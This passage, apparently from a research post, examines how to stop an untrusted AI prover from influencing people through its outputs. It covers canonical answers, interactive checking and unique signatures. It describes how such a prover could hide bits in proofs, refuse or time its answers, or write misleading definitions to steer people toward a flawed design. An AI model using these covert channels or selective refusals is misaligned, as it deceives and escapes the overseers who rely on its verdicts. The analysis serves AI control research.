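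The prover can also be required to return the first valid program or design in a fixed order, such as shortest first, with ties broken alphabetically. The trusted party has to set the order, because a prover that chose it could put any valid answer first. The first program that meets a careless specification may still be harmful, but the prover won't have picked it for that reason.

### Finding a four-bit answer by yes-or-no questions

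In the LessWrong proposal for an interactive oracle, a trusted party extracts the first valid answer one bit at a time. Suppose people want a factor of 143 that is greater than 1 and fits in four binary digits. The valid answers are 11 (1011 in binary) and 13 (1101). The trusted party asks the oracle whether any valid answer starts with a given string, and extends the string according to the reply.

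| Is there a valid answer that starts with... | Reply | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | None of the numbers from 0 to 7 qualifies |
| 10 | Yes | 1011 qualifies |
| 100 | No | Neither 8 nor 9 qualifies |
| 1010 | No | 10 doesn't divide 143 |

Only 1011, which is 11 in binary, is left, and the trusted party confirms that 11 divides 143. An n-bit answer takes n questions. If the answer's length is unknown, the trusted party can first find the shortest possible length by asking the same kind of question.

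The prover can easily support a "yes" by showing a valid answer, which the trusted party checks and throws away. A "no" also needs a proof. Otherwise the prover could falsely answer "no" to the second question, and the search would move on to strings that start with 11, where it would find 1101. The final check wouldn't catch this, because 13 is a factor of 143. The prover would regain its one bit of choice, and in a larger problem it could steer the search to any valid answer.

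If both replies need proofs, the prover can only tell the truth or stop. The number of outcomes it can choose among then depends on when the trusted party publishes the replies. If the trusted party releases them one at a time, the prover can stop at any of the four questions or finish, which gives five outcomes, or 2.3 bits. If it releases only the finished answer or "no result", there are two outcomes.

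Christiano's 2010 post contains an earlier version of this search, with a new genie for each question. A "no" comes without proof and means only that the genie found nothing. Christiano assumes that each genie does its best on its own question because it won't sabotage itself just to harm humanity. If so, the result is the first proof the genies could find. But an untrusted prover might not have the motives this assumes.

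Christiano also mentions a faster method, borrowed from research on SAT problems with exactly one solution, that would need about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion. The usual technique in that research is to add random conditions, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions, until only one is likely to be left. The method's last question returns a whole message instead of one bit, so it is safe only if the genie can think of just one message that passes.

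### Why the first answer can be harder to find

In the example, the first "no" ruled out eight numbers, few enough for anyone to check. With a 200-bit answer, it might have to rule out 2^199 numbers. The main objection to asking for the first answer is that a prover may find a valid answer but not the first one, or may find the first one and be unable to prove that it is first.

Finding the first solution to a problem can be harder than finding any solution. If φ is a formula that nobody knows how to solve and t is a new variable, setting t to true solves "t or φ". But if we order the solutions by comparing t before the other variables, with false before true, the first solution has t false exactly when φ has a solution, so finding it means solving φ.

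SAT is NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose answers a computer can check in polynomial time. A fast method for finding first solutions would therefore make all such problems fast to solve. Reith and Vollmer (1998), in *The Complexity of Computing Optimal Assignments of Generalized Propositional Formulae*, studied restricted classes of formulas to see where the difficulty starts. For every class in their framework, finding the first solution either takes polynomial time or is complete for OptP, a class of hard optimization problems.

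*The Complexity of Optimization Problems* (Krentel, 1988) shows that finding the first solution of a single formula is as hard as anything a polynomial-time program can compute with access to a perfect SAT solver. The program can consult the solver repeatedly as it runs, and each question can depend on the earlier replies.

To see why, let the formula describe a run of the program in which the solver's replies are guessed. A guess of "yes" must come with a solution, while a guess of "no" goes unchecked, and "yes" comes before "no" in the order. No valid run contains a false "yes", because there is no solution to support it. A false "no" can occur in a valid run, but some run with the correct "yes" comes earlier. The first valid run therefore has only correct replies, and it gives the program's output. Conversely, the program can find a first solution by binary search, asking the solver one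 question per variable.

Certifying the answer is a separate difficulty. A solution to a formula shows that the formula is solvable, but nobody knows how to give every unsolvable formula a short proof that it has no solution. Goldwasser and colleagues note that, for this kind of reason, there is no known way to check in polynomial time that a solution is the formula's first.

### Asking for the shortest proof

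Sometimes the data people want is the proof itself, because they hope to learn from it. The trusted party could then ask for the shortest proof, or the alphabetically first of the shortest. Theorists have studied how hard it is to find such proofs in proof systems far simpler than Lean.

One such system, Resolution, shows that a formula has no solution. Its only rule takes "p or A" and "not p or B" and infers "A or B". A refutation is a series of such steps that ends in a contradiction. *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (2019) proves that it is NP-hard to find a refutation at most polynomially longer than the shortest one.

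The argument turns a good proof finder into a SAT solver. *Failure of Feasible Disjunction Property for k-DNF Resolution* (2020) uses it for a family of stronger systems. Given a formula F, one writes a second formula stating roughly that F has a refutation of a certain length, and runs the proof finder on this second formula. If F has a solution, it has no refutation, and a short proof can show that the second formula is false, so the proof finder succeeds quickly. If F has no solution, every refutation of the second formula is too long to find in the time allowed. Whether the proof finder succeeds therefore shows whether F has a solution. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) cites similar hardness results for two other systems, cutting planes and OBDD proofs.

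These are worst-case results, and a particular theorem may have an obvious shortest proof. But a trusted party can't count on getting a standard proof this way.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

An AI discovery in October 2026 changed some of what theorists believed about SAT. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, in which every clause has three variables, takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. An OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

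2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm also counts solutions. In principle, a trusted party could use the count to calculate the prover's residual bits exactly. It could also do the binary search without a prover by fixing the first few variables and treating a count of zero as "no".

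The discovery makes no practical difference to either task. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from the algorithm's parameters that the algorithm tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger formula.

The hardness results for Resolution also still hold. The basic result assumes only that P and NP are different, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no polynomial-time algorithm. A stronger version rules out faster-than-exponential proof finders, but it assumes that NP problems can't all be solved in time 2^(n^o(1)), and Fortnow writes that the new algorithm doesn't come close to solving them that fast.

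P versus NP remains open, and Fortnow called it "far out of reach for man or machine" in a late November post about another AI proof, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). If P equaled NP, computers could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, as Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) points out. They could also find first answers, and people would have much less need of an untrusted prover.

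### Checking a "no" by conversation

A prover can sometimes establish through conversation what it couldn't put in a short written proof. A computer can look for the first valid answer by trying candidates one after another, which may take extremely long but needs little memory. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a polynomial-time verifier with random numbers can therefore check a prover's claim that nothing comes earlier. Goldwasser and colleagues point to the sum-check protocol, which works like this:

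1. The verifier turns the condition "valid and earlier than x" into a polynomial p in n variables. It equals 1 for candidates that meet the condition and 0 for all others. "And" becomes multiplication, and "not z" becomes 1 − z.
2. The prover claims that p adds up to 0 over all 2^n candidates. All arithmetic is modulo a prime q larger than 2^n.
3. The prover sends a polynomial g in the first variable alone, which is supposed to be the sum of p over all the other variables. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total.
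4. The verifier picks a random number r and sets the first variable to r. The prover now has to show that the remaining sum is g(r), and they repeat step 3 with the next variable.
5. After n rounds every variable has a value, and the verifier computes p by itself.

If an earlier answer exists, the true total isn't 0, so the prover has to send a wrong polynomial in step 3. Two different polynomials of degree d agree in at most d places, so they will probably differ at the random number, and the prover will either be caught or have to make another false claim in the next round. The prover's chance of getting through all n rounds is at most nd/q. For 200 variables and a degree of 1,000, that is less than 1 in 10^54.

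The verifier has little to do, but the prover may have to add up the values of 2^n candidates. An AI that found one answer by insight might be unable to compute that sum. The LessWrong proposal acknowledges that the extra work could make the approach useless.

### Proofs that allow only one answer

The first answer is just one way to choose a standard answer, and another might be easier to certify. Goldwasser and colleagues define a pseudo-deterministic proof to cover all of them. For each solvable input x there has to be one canonical solution s(x), with two guarantees:

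- some prover can get the verifier to output s(x) with probability at least 2/3;
- whatever a prover does, the verifier outputs either s(x) or nothing with probability at least 2/3.

Repeating the protocol brings both probabilities as close to 1 as anyone wants. Apart from a tiny chance of error, a dishonest prover can then choose only between the canonical answer and no answer.

Their main example is graph isomorphism. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of the first can make its links match those of the second. For example, the first graph could be a square with links 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1, and the second could have links 1–3, 3–2, 2–4 and 4–1. A square looks the same after four rotations and four reflections, so there are eight valid relabellings and the prover has three bits of choice.

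The prover must supply any relabelling, along with all the first graph's symmetries or a short list that generates them. The verifier combines the relabelling with the symmetries to map point 1 to the lowest possible label, then does the same for point 2 using only the symmetries that keep point 1 in place, and so on. If the prover's relabelling maps 1, 2, 3, 4 to 2, 4, 1, 3, the verifier changes this to 1, 3, 2, 4. All eight relabellings give the same result.

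This fails if the prover leaves out some symmetries, so the prover has to show that there are no others. The verifier can reduce that to checking that certain pairs of graphs are not isomorphic. For each pair, it secretly picks one graph, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it picked. A powerful prover can always tell if the graphs are not isomorphic, but it can only guess if they are, because the shuffled graph could have come from either. The verifier runs all these tests at the same time, so the number of rounds doesn't grow with the size of the graphs.

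*Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) adds that the prover for this protocol needs only quasi-polynomial time, slightly more than polynomial, because a known algorithm solves graph isomorphism that quickly.

NP-complete problems probably don't have such proofs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if one did have such a proof with a constant number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard problem classes built on NP, would collapse to its third level. They consider a collapse unlikely.

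Their argument compares formulas in pairs. For two formulas x and y, the winner is the one satisfied by the canonical solution to "x or y". A formula without a solution can never win. Among the solvable formulas of a given length, some formula loses to at least half of the others. We put it on a list, set aside the formulas that beat it, and repeat with the rest. The list stays short because each round at least halves what remains, and every solvable formula of that length beats something on it. To prove that a formula of that length has no solution, it is therefore enough to show that it loses to everything on the list. Such short proofs would cause the collapse.

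Three-colouring is NP-complete, so there is probably no constant-round protocol that leads to a single colouring for every map. The sum-check protocol can certify the first colouring, but its number of rounds grows with the size of the map.

Even a pseudo-deterministic proof fixes only the verifier's output. The prover may have many ways to write its messages, which could still carry hidden bits to anyone who sees them. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast pseudo-deterministic proofs with unambiguous interactive proofs, in which the prover has only one successful strategy.

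### Subliminal channels and unique signatures

Cryptographers met the same problem in the 1980s. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traces it to plans for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. A host would relay coded messages between two other parties, first decrypting each one to check that it contained only the agreed information. If every message has two valid encodings that decrypt to the same text, the host finds nothing wrong with either, but a receiver who knows both encryption keys can tell which encoding the sender chose and so learns one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

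Digital signatures can have far more room for hidden data. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, a signed message is about three times as long as the message itself. One third is the message and another third's worth of bits protects against forgery, which leaves a third unused. The signer is supposed to pick a random number for each signature. Simmons replaced it with a hidden message as long as the open one, and the signature still passed every check. Desmedt responded in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* with a practical system that provably has no such hidden channel, meant for treaty verification and messages between banks.

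A signature scheme is unique if each message has exactly one valid signature under a given public key. Ateniese, Magri and Venturi (2015), in *Subversion-Resilient Signatures*, prove that unique signatures remain secure even if an attacker has replaced the signing software, as long as the replacement still produces valid signatures. Without uniqueness, the attacker may need only one random bit per signature to leak the signing key over time.

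Making the honest signing procedure deterministic doesn't remove the signer's choice if the checker accepts other signatures as well. This is why Ateniese and colleagues' attacks also work on some deterministic schemes. Similarly, the freedom of an AI that supplies witnesses depends on how many answers the checker accepts, even if an honest prover would always give the same one.

For some schemes without unique signatures, Ateniese and colleagues put a trusted filter between the signer and the public. The filter checks each signature and replaces it with a random valid signature on the same message, so the signer's choice has no effect on what anyone receives. A trusted party could treat the map of Australia similarly by shuffling the three colours and picking Tasmania's colour at random. Shuffling alone would hide some of the prover's choice, but an accomplice could still see which mainland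 regions Tasmania matched.

The filter must shut down permanently after the first invalid signature. Ateniese and colleagues prove that every filter needs this rule, because software that could produce invalid signatures at chosen times could use the failures to leak the key.

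## What a prover can still influence, and what readers lose

A filter for digital signatures can shut down after one failure because honest signing software almost never fails, but AI provers fail often. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a test in which four AI systems tried ten research problems whose solutions nobody had posted online. For three of the problems, no system produced a solution that the referees would pass. A trusted party that checks and discards proofs therefore has to accept "no result" as an ordinary reply, and the prover can deliberately cause that reply at any time.

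### Choosing which theorems to prove

Suppose people ask q questions and the prover can find a proof for each. It can supply or withhold each proof, so there are 2^q possible lists of verdicts and the prover has up to q bits of choice. With 100 questions, it has up to 100 bits, enough for 20 letters in a five-bit code.

A prover that refused half the questions might look suspicious, but it doesn't need to refuse many. If it refuses at most five, there are C(100,0) + C(100,1) + ... + C(100,5) possible lists, where C(100,k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of 100.

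| What the trusted party publishes about 100 provable statements | Possible outputs | Residual bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every verdict | 2^100 | 100 |
| Every verdict, if the prover refuses at most five times | 79,375,496 | 26.2 |
| Every verdict, if the prover refuses at most once | 101 | 6.7 |
| Only how many statements it proved | 101 | 6.7 |
| Only whether it proved all of them | 2 | 1 |

The last row looks attractive, but then a single honest failure wipes out 99 successes.

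Refusals can also do harm without an accomplice, because people use the replies they get to decide what to ask next. Suppose engineers have eight designs for a controller. They ask about one design at a time and plan to build the first that provably meets the specification. If all eight meet it, the prover can choose which one gets built by refusing to prove the designs that come before it. The prover has only 3.2 bits of choice (one of eight designs, or none), and every verdict it allows is true. But if the specification misses a flaw in one of the designs, the prover can pick that design.

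The LessWrong proposal for an interactive oracle concedes that this may be a fatal problem, since an AI could guide people towards a dangerous plan through a series of refusals, but it offers two replies.

One option is to commit to the questions in advance. If people ask all 100 whatever happens, the prover can't influence what they ask, though it can still send its 100 bits. But in real research, later questions usually depend on earlier answers. People could instead commit to a plan with branches, such as "ask B if A has a proof, and C otherwise". The prover would then choose only among branches that people had approved. However, a plan with ten forks can have 1,024 endings, and somebody would have to vet them all. According to the proposal itself, committing in advance could be a severe handicap.

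The other reply is to compare provers. If the trusted party reports "valid" whenever any of several provers supplies a proof, one prover can't suppress a theorem that another is willing to prove. People can also stop using an AI that fails on the kind of question it normally solves. Comparing provers works less well if they are copies of one model, since the copies would probably refuse the same questions. Different models might cooperate too. In Yudkowsky's dialogue about the provability oracle, Bob insists that an AI could coordinate even with future AIs.

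Comparing provers is least useful when one is far ahead of the rest, because people then have to guess whether it could have answered, and they are bad at guessing this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as of July, and around 2035 just before Alpöge released one. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date. But Claude, when asked for the probability of a proof within 40 days, answered 0.05%. An AI that had found the proof and kept quiet would have aroused no suspicion.

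### Choosing when to answer

If the trusted party publishes each verdict as soon as it has one, a prover that already holds a proof can choose when to submit it. Someone who reads the clock to the second can distinguish 86,400 moments in a day. Counting refusal as one more outcome, the prover could send 16.4 bits per statement, or about 205 characters of ordinary text over 100 statements.

The remedy is a fixed deadline. The trusted party publishes nothing before it and counts any later proof as "no result", so readers can't tell whether a proof arrived in the first minute or the last. The prover then controls only one bit, whether there is a result. Checking must also finish before the deadline, and it can take a long time for a very large proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that some of the kernel runs on the Riemann proof still had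 no verdict on the second morning. A prover could submit a proof that is too slow to check in time, but this would give it no more influence than refusing.

A deadline makes people wait for answers that are already available, and it discards proofs that arrive slightly late. If the trusted party responds by asking again, the prover regains some choice over timing. With k deadlines for one statement, the prover can succeed at any one of them or never, so its choice can convey log₂(k + 1) bits.

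### Statements that the AI writes

These counts all assume that people wrote the statements. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice finally suggests letting the AI propose theorems, for example by showing what a "tiling agent" looks like, meaning an AI that can build successors of its own kind without losing its good properties. Bob answers that such a design could contain a decision-theory trick that lets the AI take over. He mentions blackmail as one of several ways researchers already know an AI design could go wrong.

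Proof checking doesn't protect against this, because the theorem about the design may well be true. Discarding the proof doesn't either, because the design is part of the statement, and people have to keep the statement to know what the verdict is about.

A prover that writes definitions can also mislead people about what it has proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a plausible but wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first definition below is that version with the letters changed.

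```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n

theorem refuted : ¬ Fermat :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An honest prover would fail to prove it. An untrusted prover that may choose its own theorems could submit `refuted`, which is valid, and anyone who saw only the name and the verdict would think that Fermat's Last Theorem had been disproved.

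A Lean expert would notice this mistake in a two-line definition, but mistakes in longer definitions are harder to spot. Axiom, an AI company, announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Buzzard found that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and he hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He thinks by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is reasonable evidence against an accidental error, since most such errors make a theorem false, but it is weak evidence against manipulation by an untrusted prover, which could adjust the definitions until it had something it could prove. With one binary choice per line, the prover could also hide 700 characters of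 text in the 5,600 lines.

People don't always read the statement closely, even when they could. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. One of the papers claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper.

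The safest course is for people to write the definitions or take them from a library that experts have vetted, as with the Riemann hypothesis. In other fields that can be a lot of work. A draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

### How a true theorem can persuade

People react to what a theorem is about, even when the verdict contains none of the prover's own words. Almost nobody had read any of the Riemann proof when Mowshowitz collected responses to it five days after its release. In that time, the chance on a prediction market that someone settles P versus NP before 2028 had risen from 5% to over 50%, which Mowshowitz thought was an overreaction. Yudkowsky compared the news to a private company announcing it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium. A one-bit verdict that the theorem had been proved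 could have caused both responses.

The announcement itself also influenced readers. It came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, as Maier notes, and Alpöge rejected the cynical explanation for the timing. Alpöge had also written that a prose version of the proof ran to over 250,000 pages, which the independent kernels that checked the theorem could not verify. Newspapers and blogs repeated the figure, and one mathematician told reporters that the length surprised him more than the claim itself. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted three days after the release that the number was a joke and that the text had about 60,000 pages.

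A prover that only answers fixed questions can't add claims of its own, but it can still select which truths people hear. For example, a hospital might be considering an infusion pump that may give a double dose after a power cut. It asks the prover to prove ten safety properties and to say whether any sequence of events leads to a double dose. The prover proves the ten properties but refuses to answer the last question. All ten verdicts are true, but together they make the pump look safe. The hospital can protect itself by demanding a proof that no double dose can occur, so that a refusal never counts in the pump's favour.

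### What people lose with the proof

In the 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston argued that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding, and that theorems are only part of this. People who are new to computers, Thurston wrote, may print out the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they didn't really want them. Similarly, Thurston thought that few people seriously doubted the four-colour theorem after Appel and Haken proved it with a massive computation, and that the proof was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true.

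As a young man, Thurston proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a couple of years most researchers had left the field, although plenty of approachable questions remained. Thurston thought they left partly because his papers relied on background that few readers shared, and partly because other people wanted understanding and credit of their own. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent explanatory notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. If published but difficult proofs could drive researchers out of a field, many theorems reported as true with no proof to read might do so faster.

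Discarding the proof also leaves everyone except the trusted party relying on testimony that the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can go through it themselves. A zero-knowledge certificate would restore independent evidence that the theorem is true, but it wouldn't explain why.

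Mathematicians complained about the Riemann proof even though they could download it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard from a news report: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling the proof's ideas would take years.

That work had nevertheless started, because people had the files. Rubinstein posted a 164-page draft guide to the proof one day after its release and a 265-page version the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen further claims that it doesn't prove, so it is far from a full explanation. Jay reports that other volunteers found the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including much established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. If a trusted party had destroyed the files, people would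 have had no guide or rewrite and could not have reused any of those tools.

A proof that is kept may still explain very little. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the example of a proof that works only because a machine can go through vast numbers of cases, with no unifying idea behind them. Mathematicians would lose less if such a proof were destroyed, but nobody can tell in advance whether the prover will send a proof like this or one that explains more.

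Tao thinks the most valuable stage of the work comes long after the first proof, when mathematicians find a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof" and fit it into the rest of their subject. They can sometimes do this from a bad first proof, but not if they are told only that a valid proof exists. Knowing that the statement is true would at least save them from trying to refute it.

In *Discussion*, a forum thread about AI-written proofs, Buzzard, Rute and colleagues (2025) debated what else a finished proof leaves out. Tao wrote there that people's insights often show in the order in which they present an argument and in their changes of notation. A prover can also hide a message most easily in its choice of order and names, so a trusted party that removes this choice also removes one way for an honest prover to explain its argument. Tao had recently been working with AlphaEvolve,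 an AI system that improves programs by repeated trial, and found its record of intermediate attempts in some ways more interesting than the final results. The discard procedure would have to destroy such records too.

In the same thread, Joseph Myers raised the concern that an AI might write a thousand tidy proofs for a formal library on top of awkward definitions without ever suggesting that the definitions should change. People who saw the proofs might notice the same clumsy step again and again, but if they saw only the verdicts, they would keep the bad definitions. Emily Riehl wanted to hold AI-generated proofs to a higher standard than human ones, with a text in ordinary language as well as a formal check, so a one-bit verdict would never be enough.

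### When only the existence of a proof matters

Software engineers have less reason to regret losing a proof. Langley, who argues that only a proof's existence matters once the statement is right, wrote a decompressor for the Zstandard file format in Lean to see how well AI could handle the proofs. Its users want their files back intact and don't expect to learn anything from the proof that guarantees this.

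Langley allows two exceptions, the first of which is maintenance. The team that verified seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C code. The proofs have to change when the code does, so the team needed to structure them for easy repair. Langley suspects that ease of repair will matter much less if an AI can write a new proof after every change.

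However, each new version of the program gives an untrusted prover another chance to refuse. A project with 50 releases a year gives the prover 50 more bits and lets it decide which updates go out on time. The developers would also lose the clues that a failed proof normally gives. Langley describes working for hours on a goal only to realise that it is false, which at least reveals a bug. But "no result" from an untrusted prover could mean a bug, a hard theorem or a deliberate refusal.

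The second exception is the computing resources that checking requires. Some proofs make a type checker use enormous amounts of memory, although the AI-written proofs in Langley's small tests did not. A trusted party that discards proofs needs to check each one only once. It can set a memory limit and report "no result" for any proof that exceeds it.

People still need to understand verified software, but they need to understand the program rather than the proof. *Proof automation in a language* (Langley, November 2026) discusses how the same AI tools could make programs easier to understand. The program and its specification remain after the proof is discarded, but if an AI wrote the program, the AI's choices remain in it too.

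Yudkowsky has gone further than Langley in welcoming unexplained proofs. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a LessWrong post, quotes him as saying that if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, without having to explain them, building such an AI would immediately become the obvious research goal. He thought a narrow theorem prover might be much easier to build safely than an AI with general goals. But he didn't know of any theorem whose proof would save the world, which is Bob's complaint about the oracle.

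### Whether a normalized proof is easier to read

For very small proofs, publishing a normal form is a good compromise, since readers get a proof and the prover loses some of its choices. The padded proof of the swap theorem, for example, shrinks to a single line that anyone who knows the notation can follow.

Proofs probably get harder to read as they grow, even if they never become impossibly long. Thurston observed that mathematicians break proofs into intermediate results so that they don't have to hold too much logic in their heads at once. Normalization puts that logic back in one place. It also removes names and the order in which the prover introduced its lemmas, so readers lose the hints that Tao described. Baaz and co-authors' analysis of Furstenberg's proof is a partial counterexample, because removing the lemmas exposed Euclid's simpler argument. But people guided that analysis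 and already knew Euclid's proof.

The best recent evidence comes from the rewrite of the Riemann proof, although neither of its two versions is a normal form. Jay gives these figures:

| Version | Lines of code | Lines in total | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | about 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
| Compact | about 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

The same team used about four times as much code when it wrote for human readers as when it wrote for brevity, and it added documentation and a guide to the files. Normalization would remove the documentation and the structure. This is only one case, and nobody seems to have tested directly whether readers understand a normalized proof better than the original.
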